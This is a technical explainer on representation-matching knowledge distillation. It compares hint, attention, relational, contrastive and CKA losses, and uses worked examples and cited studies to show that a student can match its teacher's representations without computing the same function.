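# Representation-matching distillation: does a student network inherit its teacher's function?

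## What does it mean to match a teacher's representations, and what would count as inheriting its function?

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The teacher stays fixed, and the student is usually smaller and needs less computation to run. Most distillation trains the student on the teacher's outputs. Representation-matching distillation also trains it on the teacher's internal activity, the numbers passed from layer to layer as the teacher computes an answer. Engineers mostly use this to get better small networks, and it often works. But a student's good performance doesn't show that it does what the teacher does.

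### Layers, representations and readouts

A photograph enters a network as a long list of numbers, a few for each pixel. The first layer multiplies these numbers by adjustable weights, adds the products in many combinations, and applies a simple rule to each sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. The result is a new list of numbers, called activations, and the next layer does the same to that list. The last layer gives one score for each possible answer. Training changes the weights in many small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the network is from what the trainer wants.

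A neural network is a chain of functions, so a three-layer network computes f(x) = f₃(f₂(f₁(x))). In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) define a layer's representation as the table of its activations on N inputs, with one row per input and one column per unit. For a thousand photographs and a layer of 512 units, the table is 1,000 by 512. Each row is a point in a 512-dimensional space, and the representation's geometry is the arrangement of these points, including which photographs lie close together and which lie far apart.

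Everything after the chosen layer is the readout. If h is the layers up to the chosen one and g is the readout, the whole network is f(x) = g(h(x)). Its function is f on every possible input, including inputs not used in training. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) describes a network's knowledge this way, as "a learned mapping from input vectors to output vectors". A loss on the representation constrains only h, and only at the inputs in the table. The rest of the training determines the student's g.

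### Training on outputs

A classifier's last layer gives each class i a raw score zᵢ, the logit. A formula known as the softmax turns logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature. At T = 1 the formula gives the network's ordinary probabilities, and a higher T flattens them. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, give the example of a cat photograph for which the teacher's probabilities are 0.72 for cat, 0.20 for fox, 0.06 for dog and 0.02 for rabbit. The label is only "cat", but the teacher's probabilities also show that this particular cat looks a good deal like a fox. If those are the values at T = 1, then T = 4 turns them into roughly 0.37, 0.27, 0.20 and 0.15, so the other three classes count for much more in training.

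Output distillation usually combines the true labels with the teacher's probabilities:

L = (1 − α) · H(y, q(1)) + α · T² · KL(p(T) ‖ q(T))

Here p(T) and q(T) are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at temperature T. H is the ordinary classification loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the correct label y. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ), which is zero only when p and q are identical. The weight α sets the teacher's influence on the loss. The factor T² compensates for the gradient of the KL term, which shrinks as 1/T². Without this factor, changing the temperature would also change the balance between teacher and labels. At very high temperatures, the KL term is approximately proportional to the squared error between the two networks' logits, provided each set of logits averages to zero.

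Hinton and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits. A small network made 146 test errors when it trained alone and 74 when it also matched a large network's softened outputs. The large network made 67. They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After one adjustment to the student's bias against answering "3", it got 98.6% of the test 3s right. It had learned about 3s from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to other digits.

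### Why anyone matched the inner layers

Representation matching was originally a practical way to train students that were deeper than their teachers but much thinner. Such networks were hard to train. In *FitNets*, Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014) found that, for networks limited to about 30 million multiplications per image, ordinary training failed beyond five layers and output distillation failed beyond seven. So they first trained the lower part of the student with a hint loss, which is the squared error between the teacher's activations at a middle layer and a learned projection of the student's. They then trained the whole student with output distillation. With this method, thirteen-layer students trained successfully. On handwritten digits, one student design had an error of 1.9% with labels alone, 0.65% with output distillation and 0.51% with hints added. The teacher's error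 was 0.55%, so the best student was slightly more accurate than its teacher and could not have been an exact copy. Romero and colleagues attributed the gain to a better starting point for the rest of training.

Later methods compared relations among inputs instead of the activations themselves. A relational loss penalises the student when two photographs are close together in the teacher's representation but far apart in its own, or the reverse. A common way to record these relations is the Gram matrix, which holds the inner product of every pair of rows in the representation. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) scores the similarity of two centered Gram matrices from 0 to 1, where 1 means they are equal up to scale. Fang and colleagues point out that relational losses suit teachers and students of very different design, because nobody has to decide which teacher unit corresponds to which student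 unit.

### Four kinds of success

Reports of successful distillation can mean at least four things, and a student can have one without the others.

Most papers report accuracy, the share of inputs that the student gets right. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, calls the inference from equal scores to equal capabilities the "retention assumption" and argues that it has no logical basis. Accuracy can rise even without a teacher to learn from. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, replaced the teacher's probabilities with equal probabilities for every class and kept the rest of the procedure. This replacement frequently produced the largest accuracy gains in their experiments.

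Agreement is the share of inputs on which student and teacher predict the same class, right or wrong. Accuracy constrains it only loosely. Suppose three classifiers each label 1,000 photographs of ten kinds of animal with 80% accuracy. Classifier A gets only photographs 1 to 200 wrong, and classifier B gets only 201 to 400 wrong, so they agree on the other 600, or 60%. Classifier C makes the same mistakes as A, with the same wrong labels, so it agrees with A on all 1,000.

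Agreement between a student and its teacher also needs to be compared with the agreement expected without distillation. Two classifiers with 80% accuracy and unrelated errors will both be right on about 64% of the photographs (0.8 × 0.8), so 64% agreement would not be evidence of imitation. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) make the same point in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, using independent models with no distillation between them. A model with 75% accuracy must agree with a model with 95% accuracy on at least 70% of inputs, while a model with 55% accuracy can agree with the 95% model on at most 60%.

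Error consistency is a standard correction, which *Beyond accuracy* (2020) applies to networks and people. It takes the share of inputs on which two classifiers are both right or both wrong, subtracts the share expected from their accuracies alone, and divides by one minus that expected share. A and B score (0.60 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = −0.25, and A and C score 1. However, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) shows that two classifiers with very different accuracies cannot score high, however similar their errors are. This is a problem for distillation because the student is often less accurate than the teacher.

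A student can also share one particular trait with its teacher, such as indifference to colour or a habit of overconfidence. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, made two versions of one language model, one more willing to accept harm to people for the sake of an operational goal and one less willing. Both versions answered the same reasoning and knowledge questions, and Tang and Yen trained students on correct answers only. One student model avoided the harmful option in 31% of test scenarios after learning from the harm-accepting teacher and in 59% after learning from the harm-avoiding one. Its scores on unseen science questions were 58% and 56%, so nobody looking at accuracy would have noticed. (Teachers built on a second language model had a weaker effect, and on one student almost none.)

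A network's function also includes its behaviour on out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source or condition than the training data, such as sketches for a network trained on photographs. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (Ojha, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared teachers with students that had trained without them. Teacher and student chose the same class for at least 75% of ordinary photographs but for no more than 40% of sketches, so two quite different functions can look alike on easy, familiar inputs.

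### The inheritance test

Here, a trait counts as inherited only if it meets two conditions. First, the distilled student must have more of it than an independent student, one with the same architecture trained without a teacher. Second, the trait must vary with the teacher in a teacher-swap control, which repeats the distillation with a different teacher of equal accuracy.

Neither comparison is enough alone. Soft targets stabilize a student's training whatever their source, so a distilled student may beat the independent one for reasons unrelated to what its teacher learned. Swapping teachers detects this. But the swap still needs the independent student as a baseline, since two distilled students may differ only because one teacher kept its student from learning something it would otherwise have learned from the data.

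Ojha and colleagues ran both comparisons on colour. They trained a teacher on photographs with randomly altered brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, then distilled it into a student using unaltered photographs. They measured how often each network gave a photograph and its recoloured copy the same class. The teacher did so 92.5% of the time, the independent student 71.3%, and the student trained by output distillation 82.1%. When they repeated the distillation with a teacher of the same architecture but no colour training, the student's score dropped considerably. By this test, the distilled student inherited some of the teacher's invariance to colour, closing about half the gap between the independent student and the teacher.

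The independent student matters for a less obvious reason too. Abbasi (2026), in *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers*, worked with networks that recognise which web service a stream of encrypted traffic belongs to. There were two teachers of nearly equal accuracy, an ensemble of five networks and a single wide one. Abbasi asked whether a student's scores for how unfamiliar each piece of traffic looked would follow its own teacher's scores. The independent student's scores already correlated at 0.749 with the ensemble's and at 0.707 with the wide network's, although it had learned from neither. A raw comparison would have credited that preference to distillation. Abbasi therefore subtracted it:

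shift = [r(S, own) − r(S, other)] − [r(S₀, own) − r(S₀, other)]

where r is the correlation, S the distilled student, S₀ the independent one, and "own" and "other" the two teachers. At T = 4 the shifts were +0.007 for the ensemble's student and +0.026 for the wide network's. These are small, though statistically distinguishable from zero. At T = 1 both were zero. A teacher with 96% accuracy puts nearly all its probability on one class at T = 1, so its outputs tell the student little more than the labels do. T = 1 was also the temperature that gave the best accuracy, so tuning for accuracy had selected the setting that passed on nothing specific to the teacher.

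The temperature result may not hold generally. Mason-Williams and colleagues found instead that similarity to the teacher fell as temperature rose. Their loss, as printed, has no T² factor, so raising the temperature would also weaken the teacher's influence on training. That could explain part of the conflict, but neither study tests it.

### Human teachers

Researchers also use similarity losses to align networks with people, replacing the teacher with human similarity judgments or brain recordings. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) describes a model aligned with human choices of the odd one out among three objects. It tests the model on 453,642 held-out triplets and compares the model's representations with brain activity. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) measures "behavioral alignment"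 as the correlation between two tables of distances, one from the model's representations and one from people's similarity judgments. Judging similarity is a human behaviour, but inferring that the network also classifies, errs and copes with strange inputs as a person would requires assuming that matched geometry brings matched behaviour.

That assumption is hard to check in people. A volunteer can answer only so many questions, a brain recording covers only the images shown in the scanner, and nobody can produce a second person who is equally accurate but differs in one chosen trait. The check is easier with a machine teacher, because researchers can get its output for any input, as often as they like, and can train a second teacher that differs in this way.

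In one such check, Abbasi compared a student that matched the pairwise similarities in a teacher's features with one that matched the same teacher's outputs. The test measured how well a detector that reads a network's inner features could pick out unfamiliar traffic, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The student that matched outputs scored 0.078 higher than the independent student, while the one that matched similarities scored 0.014 higher, which was not distinguishable from zero. Abbasi tried only one, untuned weight for the similarity loss, so a better setting might narrow the gap. Because the teacher is a network, anyone can rerun the comparison to check.

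## What does each representation-matching loss constrain?

The obvious way to match two representations is to minimize squared error, the sum of the squared differences between the student's and teacher's activations on each input. This works only if the two layers have the same number of units. It also requires each student unit to respond like the teacher unit in the same position, which is stricter than most researchers want because the order of units in a layer is arbitrary. They have relaxed this requirement in several ways, each of which leaves the student free to differ from the teacher in some respect.

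A small example makes the differences visible. Suppose the matched layers have two units each, and four inputs produce these activations:

Teacher: (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1)

Rotated student: (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1), (1, 0)

Stretched student: (1, 0), (0, 2), (−1, 0), (0, −2)

The teacher's points are the corners of a square. The rotated student's points form the same square turned by 90 degrees, and its squared error is 2 on every input. For example, the error on the first input is (1 − 0)² + (0 − 1)² = 2. A student whose units always output 0 would have an error of only 1 per input, so a perfect but rotated copy of the square scores worse on plain squared error than no representation at all. The stretched student's square is not rotated, but it is twice as tall.

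### The hint loss

Romero and colleagues' hint loss puts a learned projection between the two layers:

L = ½ ‖u(x) − r(v(x))‖²

Here u(x) is the teacher's activations, v(x) is the student's, and r is the projection, which is trained together with the student. In the example, r can learn to rotate the turned square back or to halve the height of the stretched one, and the loss falls to zero in both cases. More generally, multiplying the student's activations by any invertible matrix doesn't change the lowest achievable loss, because r can learn the inverse.

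The projection also lets the two widths differ. Romero and colleagues matched middle layers, because matching a deeper student layer constrains more of the student. A convolutional layer's activations form a grid of positions, with several channels at each. For these layers they used a small convolutional projection, which applies the same weights at every position. Connecting every value in a 10 × 10 grid of 32 channels to every value in an 8 × 8 grid of 192 channels would take 39 million weights, whereas a 3 × 3 convolution takes about 55,000.

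The hint loss was the only loss in the first of the two training stages, so it needed no weight. Nothing in the second stage kept the student's middle layer close to the teacher's.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, relate this kind of fit to linear regression, whose success they measure by the share of variance explained:

R² = 1 − min_B ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖²

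With the teacher's representation as X and the student's as Y, R² measures how well a linear function of the student's activations predicts the teacher's. A linear hint loss requires this prediction to be accurate, but it lets the student's layer hold any amount of other information. Stretching the student's representation has no effect on R², while stretching the teacher's does, because the directions in which the teacher varies most contribute most of the error. A student with too few units to reproduce everything therefore gets the lowest loss by keeping those directions and dropping the others.

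On a small sample, matching through a learned linear projection can fail to constrain the student. If the student has at least as many units as there are inputs, and its activations for those inputs are linearly independent, some linear projection will fit any teacher's activations exactly. Kornblith and colleagues prove a general version of this for similarity measures that are invariant to all invertible linear maps. In distillation, one projection must fit the whole training set, which usually rules out this trivial solution.

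A more flexible projection weakens the constraint further. *Multi-level Knowledge Distillation via Knowledge Alignment and Correlation* (Ding, Yang and colleagues, 2020) argues for a moderately powerful projection, because a very powerful one does work that the student should learn to do and a very weak one makes training difficult.

### Attention transfer

Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Paying More Attention to Attention*, avoided the projection by comparing less. At each position in a convolutional layer, they squared the activations of all the channels and added them up:

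Q(position) = Σ_c A_c(position)²

They then scaled the resulting map to length 1 and penalised the distance between the teacher's map and the student's, summed over the matched layers:

L = (β/2) · Σ ‖Q_S / ‖Q_S‖ − Q_T / ‖Q_T‖‖

They call Q an attention map, but it is just the strength of activity at each position and is unrelated to the attention mechanism in language models. They matched the layers at the end of each main group when the teacher and student differed in depth. They set β to 1,000 divided by the product of the number of positions and the batch size, usually about 0.1.

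The map records where a layer responds strongly, but not which channels respond. If a channel for fur and a channel for metal exchanged their values, Q would stay the same. The student could even rotate its channels differently at every position in every photograph without changing the loss.

In spite of this, attention transfer gave better students than hints did. Zagoruyko and Komodakis tested both on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes. One small network had an error of 8.77% with labels alone, 8.51% when it matched the teacher's full activations and 7.93% with attention transfer. Output distillation beat both, at 7.41%. A student's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much of the teacher's representation its loss covered. (They also tried matching the gradients of the two networks' classification losses with respect to the pixels. Those gradients, unlike Q,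 depend on the readout.)

### Distances and angles

Park, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Relational Knowledge Distillation*, compared inputs with each other. Their distance loss starts from

ψ(i, j) = ‖tᵢ − tⱼ‖ / μ

where tᵢ is the teacher's representation of input i and μ is the average distance between pairs in the batch. They compute the same quantity for the student, with the student's own average, and penalise the difference for every pair. The penalty is the Huber loss, which is quadratic for differences up to 1 and linear beyond that. Their angle loss does the same for triplets, using the cosine of the angle at tⱼ between the lines to tᵢ and tₖ.

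In the square, neighbouring corners are √2 apart and opposite corners are 2 apart. Divided by the average distance, these become 0.88 and 1.24. The rotated student has the same distances and angles, so both losses are zero. In the stretched student, the scaled distances between opposite corners are 0.80 and 1.61 instead of 1.24, so the distance loss is above zero. Rotating, reflecting, shifting or uniformly enlarging the student's representation changes neither loss. Neither loss needs a projection, even if the two layers have different widths.

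For classifiers, Park and colleagues applied both losses to the last pooling layer. They added them to the ordinary label loss, with weights of 25 for distances and 50 for angles, and used batches of 128. Each batch has 8,128 pairs but about a million angles. Ding and colleagues object to the computation this requires, which grows with the cube of the batch size. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the student's accuracy was 71.3% with labels alone, 73.0% with both relational losses, 74.3% with output distillation and 74.7% with everything combined.

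Park and colleagues warn against using these losses alone on a layer where the individual values matter, such as the softmax. If a student swapped its "cat" and "dog" scores on every photograph, all the distances and angles would stay the same.

Batches impose another limit, because the loss compares two inputs only when they are in the same batch. With 50,000 training images in random batches of 128, about one pair in 400 shares a batch during each pass through the data. After 200 passes, the loss has compared about 40% of all pairs at least once.

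### Similarity-preserving distillation

The Gram matrix offers another way to compare pairs. Tung and Mori (2019), in *Similarity-Preserving Knowledge Distillation*, compute this matrix for each batch and divide each row by its length. With G_T and G_S for the teacher's and student's row-normalised matrices, and b for the batch size, the loss is

L = (1/b²) · ‖G_T − G_S‖²_F

The subscript F marks the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Tung and Mori used the last convolutional layer, batches of 128 and a weight of 3,000. The large weight offsets a small loss, which stays below 4/b, or about 0.03, because each row has length 1. Adding earlier layers did not improve the results. Across five pairs of teacher and student on CIFAR-10, this loss reduced the error by 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points compared with training on labels alone, and it did better than output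 distillation for every pair.

The teacher's Gram matrix in the four-point example, before row normalisation, is

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| **2** | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **3** | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **4** | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The rotated student has the same matrix as the teacher, so its loss is zero. The stretched student's loss is also zero, because its second and fourth rows are four times as large as the teacher's and dividing each row by its length removes the difference.

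This happens because the representations of inputs 1 and 3 are perpendicular to those of inputs 2 and 4. When representations fall into perpendicular groups, each group can be rescaled separately without changing the loss. Otherwise, the loss stays the same only if all the representations are rescaled by the same factor. Trained classifiers can come close to having perpendicular groups. Tung and Mori's pictures of Gram matrices from the last convolutional layer show high similarity within each class and low similarity between classes, so the loss probably constrains the relative scales of the classes' representations only weakly.

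Inner products also depend on where the points lie relative to the origin. Adding the same vector to every representation would preserve the distances between them but change the Gram matrix, and therefore this loss.

### Contrastive representation distillation

Tian, Krishnan and Isola's *Contrastive Representation Distillation* (2020) treats matching as a recognition problem: do this teacher representation and this student representation come from the same input? Two learned linear projections, g_T and g_S, map them into a shared space and scale them to length 1. The estimated probability that they belong together is

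h(t, s) = exp(g_T(t) · g_S(s) / τ) / [exp(g_T(t) · g_S(s) / τ) + N/M]

where τ is a temperature, N is the number of mismatched pairs for each matched pair, and M is the size of the training set. The loss adds −log h for each matched pair and −log(1 − h) for each mismatched one. Training thus pulls the student's representation of an image towards the teacher's representation of the same image and pushes it away from the teacher's representations of other images. *Feature Distillation With Guided Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (2020) applies the same rule at the penultimate layer, immediately before the logits.

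Tian and colleagues drew 16,384 mismatched examples for each matched one and gave the loss a weight of 0.8. A batch is too small to supply that many, so the method stores representations of the whole training set from both networks. *Contrastive Representation Distillation via Multi-Scale Feature Decoupling* (2025) criticises this use of memory and draws its comparisons from a single batch. *Representational Difference Distillation* (2026) builds on Tian and colleagues' code and teacher networks.

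Contrastive distillation requires the student's representation of an image to match the teacher's representation of that image better than it matches the teacher's representations of other images. Ding and colleagues class it as a relational method because it involves several inputs at once, but it doesn't compare how similar two images are in the student with how similar they are in the teacher. *Discriminative and Consistent Representation Distillation* (2024) notes that this leaves the remaining similarities free, and adds a second penalty to constrain them. Ding and colleagues also point out that randomly drawn mismatches include images of the same class, so the loss can push two cat images apart even if the teacher places them close together.

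Because both projections are linear and learned, applying any invertible linear map to the student's representation does not prevent the loss from reaching zero error on the recognition problem. The hint loss is similar in this respect.

### Centered kernel alignment

CKA began as a way to compare networks, and *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) lists it among the most widely used measures for doing so. Kornblith and colleagues' linear version takes four steps to compute.

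Let X be the teacher's representation of n inputs and Y the student's. The first step is to form the two Gram matrices:

K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ

Both are n by n, whatever the widths of the layers.

The second step is centering, which subtracts from each unit its average over the n inputs. On the Gram matrices this amounts to

K̄ = HKH and L̄ = HLH, with H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and 11ᵀ is a matrix of ones. After this step it no longer matters where the cloud of points lies relative to zero.

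The third step multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results:

⟨K̄, L̄⟩ = Σᵢⱼ K̄ᵢⱼ L̄ᵢⱼ = ‖ȲᵀX̄‖²_F

The sum is large when the same pairs of inputs are similar in both networks. The right-hand side gives the same number in terms of units: take the inner product of every teacher unit with every student unit across the inputs, square each one and add them up. (X̄ and Ȳ are the centered representations.)

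The last step divides by the sizes of the two matrices, so that overall scale drops out:

CKA = ⟨K̄, L̄⟩ / (‖K̄‖_F ‖L̄‖_F) = ‖ȲᵀX̄‖²_F / (‖X̄ᵀX̄‖_F ‖ȲᵀȲ‖_F)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two centered Gram matrices, treated as vectors. A cosine can't exceed 1, and this one can't be negative because the numerator is a sum of squares. The norms in the denominator are not squared, although some papers, including *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), square them by mistake. With squared norms, doubling all the teacher's activations would divide the score by four.

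The four-point example is already centered. For the rotated student, the numerator is 8 and each norm is √8, so CKA is 8 / (√8 · √8) = 1. For the stretched student, CKA is 20 / (√8 · √68), or about 0.86. CKA therefore detects the stretch that the hint loss and the similarity-preserving loss both miss.

Kornblith and colleagues want the similarity score to stay the same under rotation because rotations include reorderings of the units, which should not affect a comparison of networks. They accept that the next layer could undo a stretch as easily as a rotation, but they want stretching to change the score because the representations of networks trained from different random starts tend to vary most along similar directions.

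### CKA as a training loss

A loss has to fall as the match improves, so the usual choice is 1 − CKA. Since CKA is a cosine,

1 − CKA = ½ · ‖K̄/‖K̄‖_F − L̄/‖L̄‖_F‖²_F

The loss is half the squared difference between two normalised Gram matrices. It therefore closely resembles Tung and Mori's loss, but it adds centering and uses one scale for the whole matrix instead of one for each row.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) start from this relation in *Rethinking Centered Kernel Alignment in Knowledge Distillation*, although they print the constant as 2 instead of 1 and omit the ½. They then apply Jensen's inequality to show that the average of the squared differences is at least as large as the square of the average difference. They identify the square of the average difference with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far apart the averages of two sets of points are. They argue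 that raising CKA works because it lowers an upper bound on MMD.

The algebra gives this explanation little support. The average of all the inner products in a set equals the squared length of the set's mean, and centering makes the mean zero. With centered features, the quantity labeled MMD is therefore zero for every teacher and student, and the bound only guarantees that the loss can't be negative.

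A simpler explanation for their results is that CKA keeps information about individual pairs, which MMD loses by averaging. In an object-detection test, a student scored 37.4 without distillation, 38.5 when it minimised MMD and 40.3 when it maximised CKA, while the teacher scored 41.0.

The same test shows how much CKA depends on the number of items it compares. Detection networks often train with only two to four images per graphics card. With two different inputs, CKA is always 1, because each centered representation consists of two opposite points. Zhou and colleagues therefore cut the activations into patches and compared those. Without the patches, the student scored 36.4, worse than with no distillation.

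Wide layers cause a similar problem even in larger batches. If two representations with p units each are independent random noise, their CKA on n inputs is about p / (p + n). For 512 units and a batch of 128, that is 0.8. The units in real networks are correlated, which reduces the effect, but a high CKA on a small batch is still weak evidence of a match.

For image classification, Zhou and colleagues used batches of 128 on CIFAR-100 and applied CKA to hidden features, logits, or both. On ImageNet, they gave the feature and logit terms a weight of 5 each. This version trained at 11.3 batches per second, compared with 14.3 for output distillation and 8.3 for contrastive distillation.

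In *Feature Structure Distillation with Centered Kernel Alignment in BERT Transferring*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2022) used CKA on BERT, a language model that turns each word or piece of a word into a vector. They distilled a twelve-layer teacher into a six-layer student, whose layers started as copies of the first six layers of the original BERT. They added −log CKA at the penultimate layer to ordinary output distillation. Like 1 − CKA, −log CKA is zero at a perfect match, but it grows without limit as CKA approaches zero.

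They applied it both among the words within a sentence and among the 32 sentences in a batch. To capture relations beyond a single batch, they also grouped the teacher's representations of the whole training set into 100 or 300 clusters and had the student match the relations among the cluster centres.

The combined method had a better average score than the best competing method on seven of nine language tasks, but the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level on only two. On one of those two, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the student got 66.6% right, compared with 65.4% for output distillation and 66.8% for the teacher. The average CKA between student and teacher rose to 0.958, from 0.927 for a student trained without distillation, so most of the measured match didn't come from the loss. The shared starting weights probably account for part of it, and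 the small batches may account for more, since each batch had far fewer sentences than the 98,304 numbers in each sentence's representation.

### What each loss leaves free

The table below covers each loss when applied to a hidden layer, where none of them uses the network's outputs. Zhou and colleagues' method applies CKA to the logits, which are outputs, but CKA still does not change when the logits are rotated, which includes swapping two classes' scores.

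| Loss | Unchanged if the student's representation rotates? | Unchanged by overall scale? | Unchanged by any invertible linear map? | May widths differ? | Uses the outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, no projection | No | No | No | No | No |
| Hint loss, learned linear projection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attention transfer, squared activations | Yes, for rotations of the channels | Yes | No | Yes, in number of channels | No |
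| Distances and angles | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Similarity-preserving | Yes | Yes | No, but perpendicular groups may differ in scale | Yes | No |
| Contrastive, learned linear projections | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1 − CKA | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

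## Can a student match the representation and still compute something else?

A student can have a CKA of 1 with its teacher and still disagree with it on every input. It can also have a CKA of 0.99995 after losing the only information that the answer depends on. Either case can be built with just four inputs. Retraining the readout fixes the first case but not the second, because the second student's representation no longer contains the information needed. A student can also match its teacher on every training input and still differ from it on every other input.

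### The right shape in the wrong coordinates

The four teacher points in the earlier example were (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Suppose the teacher's readout gives a representation (a, b) these scores for four classes:

A: a, B: b, C: −a, D: −b

Each network outputs the class with the highest score, so the teacher outputs A, B, C and D for inputs 1 to 4. The rotated student's points are (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, 0). When the teacher's readout is applied to these points, the student outputs B, C, D and A. The two networks' outputs differ on all four inputs, even though CKA is 1 and the distance, angle and similarity-preserving losses are all zero.

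The student has lost no information. A readout turned by the same 90 degrees repairs it:

A: b, B: −a, C: −b, D: a

The answers are now A, B, C and D again. In general, if h is the teacher's representation of an input, written as a row, W is the readout's weights and Q is a rotation, then

(hQ)(QᵀW) = h(QQᵀ)W = hW

because QQᵀ is the identity matrix. Rotating the representation alone usually changes what the network computes, while rotating the representation and counter-rotating the readout changes nothing.

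Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, builds an account of distillation on this identity. Many pairs of representation and readout compute the same function, so the function depends on both, and a loss computed only from the representation cannot determine it. In a short demonstration, Han gave one representation two different readouts and made 30 rotated and rescaled copies of each network, adjusting the readouts to preserve each network's function. Grouping the 60 copies by their normalised Gram matrices produced a single group, while grouping them by their outputs recovered the two original functions.

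On this account, output distillation transfers function directly because it requires no choice of coordinates. Plain squared error between activations has the opposite fault to CKA, since it penalises differences that the next layer could undo. When Han applied a random rotation to the activations in the twelfth layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open-weight language model, the squared error rose from 0 to about 700,000 per input, while CKA stayed at 1.

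Real networks don't allow every rotation. Many language models rescale each unit by its own learned gain before the next layer reads it, and most rotations can't be carried through that step exactly, so Han treats the identity as an approximation there. Layers that replace negative values with zero also rule out most rotations, which would require them to output negative numbers. Reordering the units is still possible and can cause just as many errors. In the example, swapping a and b makes all four answers wrong.

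### A small feature that carries the answer

In the next example, the teacher has one large feature and one small feature, and the label depends only on the small one. The student keeps the large feature and drops the small one.

| Input | Teacher's large feature | Teacher's small feature | Label | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.5 | cat | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | −0.5 | dog | 5 |
| 3 | −5 | 0.5 | cat | −5 |
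| 4 | −5 | −0.5 | dog | −5 |

Both of the teacher's features average zero, and they are orthogonal, which means that their products over the four inputs sum to zero. Their squared norms are 100 and 1. The CKA between teacher and student is therefore

CKA = 100² / (√(100² + 1²) · 100) ≈ 0.99995

Inputs 1 and 2 have different labels but the same representation in the student, so any readout must give them the same answer. The same is true of inputs 3 and 4, so the student can get at most half of the labels right. A counter-rotation can't help, because the student's representation no longer distinguishes the inputs in each pair.

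The small feature accounts for about 1% of the teacher's variance, yet losing it lowers CKA by only 0.00005. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, derive the reason. They consider a representation's principal components, which are the perpendicular directions that capture the most variance, in descending order. If noise of equal variance replaces component k, then

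CKA ≈ Σᵢ≠ₖ λᵢ² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

where λᵢ is proportional to the variance of component i. Because the variances are squared, a component with a tenth of another's variance has a hundredth of its influence. A hint loss weights components by variance without squaring it. In the example, the best linear projection would leave about 1% of the teacher's variance unexplained, which is a small error but nearly 200 times as large as 1 − CKA.

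The same weakness appears when CKA is interpreted as a comparison of linear readouts. In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) assign random target values to the inputs and fit a linear readout to each network, with a penalty on large weights. They prove that linear CKA is the average alignment between the two networks' readouts over all such tasks, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The penalty stops a readout from amplifying small features, so large features dominate the average. A high average also doesn't guarantee alignment on any particular task, and the alignment is zero for the cat-or-dog task in the example.

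This matters in practice because networks do keep important information in low-variance directions. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to output two independent features of its input, one simple and one highly nonlinear. It was perfect on both for held-out inputs, but in the layer just before the output, the simple feature explained over 50% of the variance and the nonlinear one only about 5%.

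Lampinen and colleagues then compared networks by representational similarity analysis, which, like CKA, compares tables of pairwise similarities. Networks that computed both features looked very similar to networks that computed only the simple one, and very different from networks that computed only the nonlinear one. Networks trained only on the nonlinear feature didn't look very similar to each other either, partly because a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways that are not linear transformations of one another. Learning order also matters, since training the nonlinear feature first narrowed the difference in variance.

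Larger networks have the same problem. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, starting with the smallest. They counted a change in CKA as detectable once it exceeded the usual difference between two BERT models trained from different random starts. The change became detectable only after they had deleted 97% of the components, leaving roughly 23 of 768. By then, a linear readout's accuracy at judging a sentence's sentiment had fallen from 80% to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

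Optimisation can produce the same kind of loss as those deliberate deletions. Cloos and colleagues adjusted random noise by gradient steps to maximise its CKA with recordings from monkeys' brains. High-variance components appeared first, and lower-variance ones only once the score was already high. In one set of recordings, the monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the motion of dots on a screen. Even when the optimised data reached a CKA near 1, a decoder distinguished the two conditions less accurately from that data than from the real recordings.

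### Inputs outside the matched set

As noted earlier, a representation-matching loss constrains the student only on the training inputs.

If a pixel is black, with value zero, in every training image, the weights leading from it always multiply zero. No training loss therefore depends on those weights, whether it compares representations, outputs or labels. If the pixel is not black in a new photograph, the weights affect everything computed after them.

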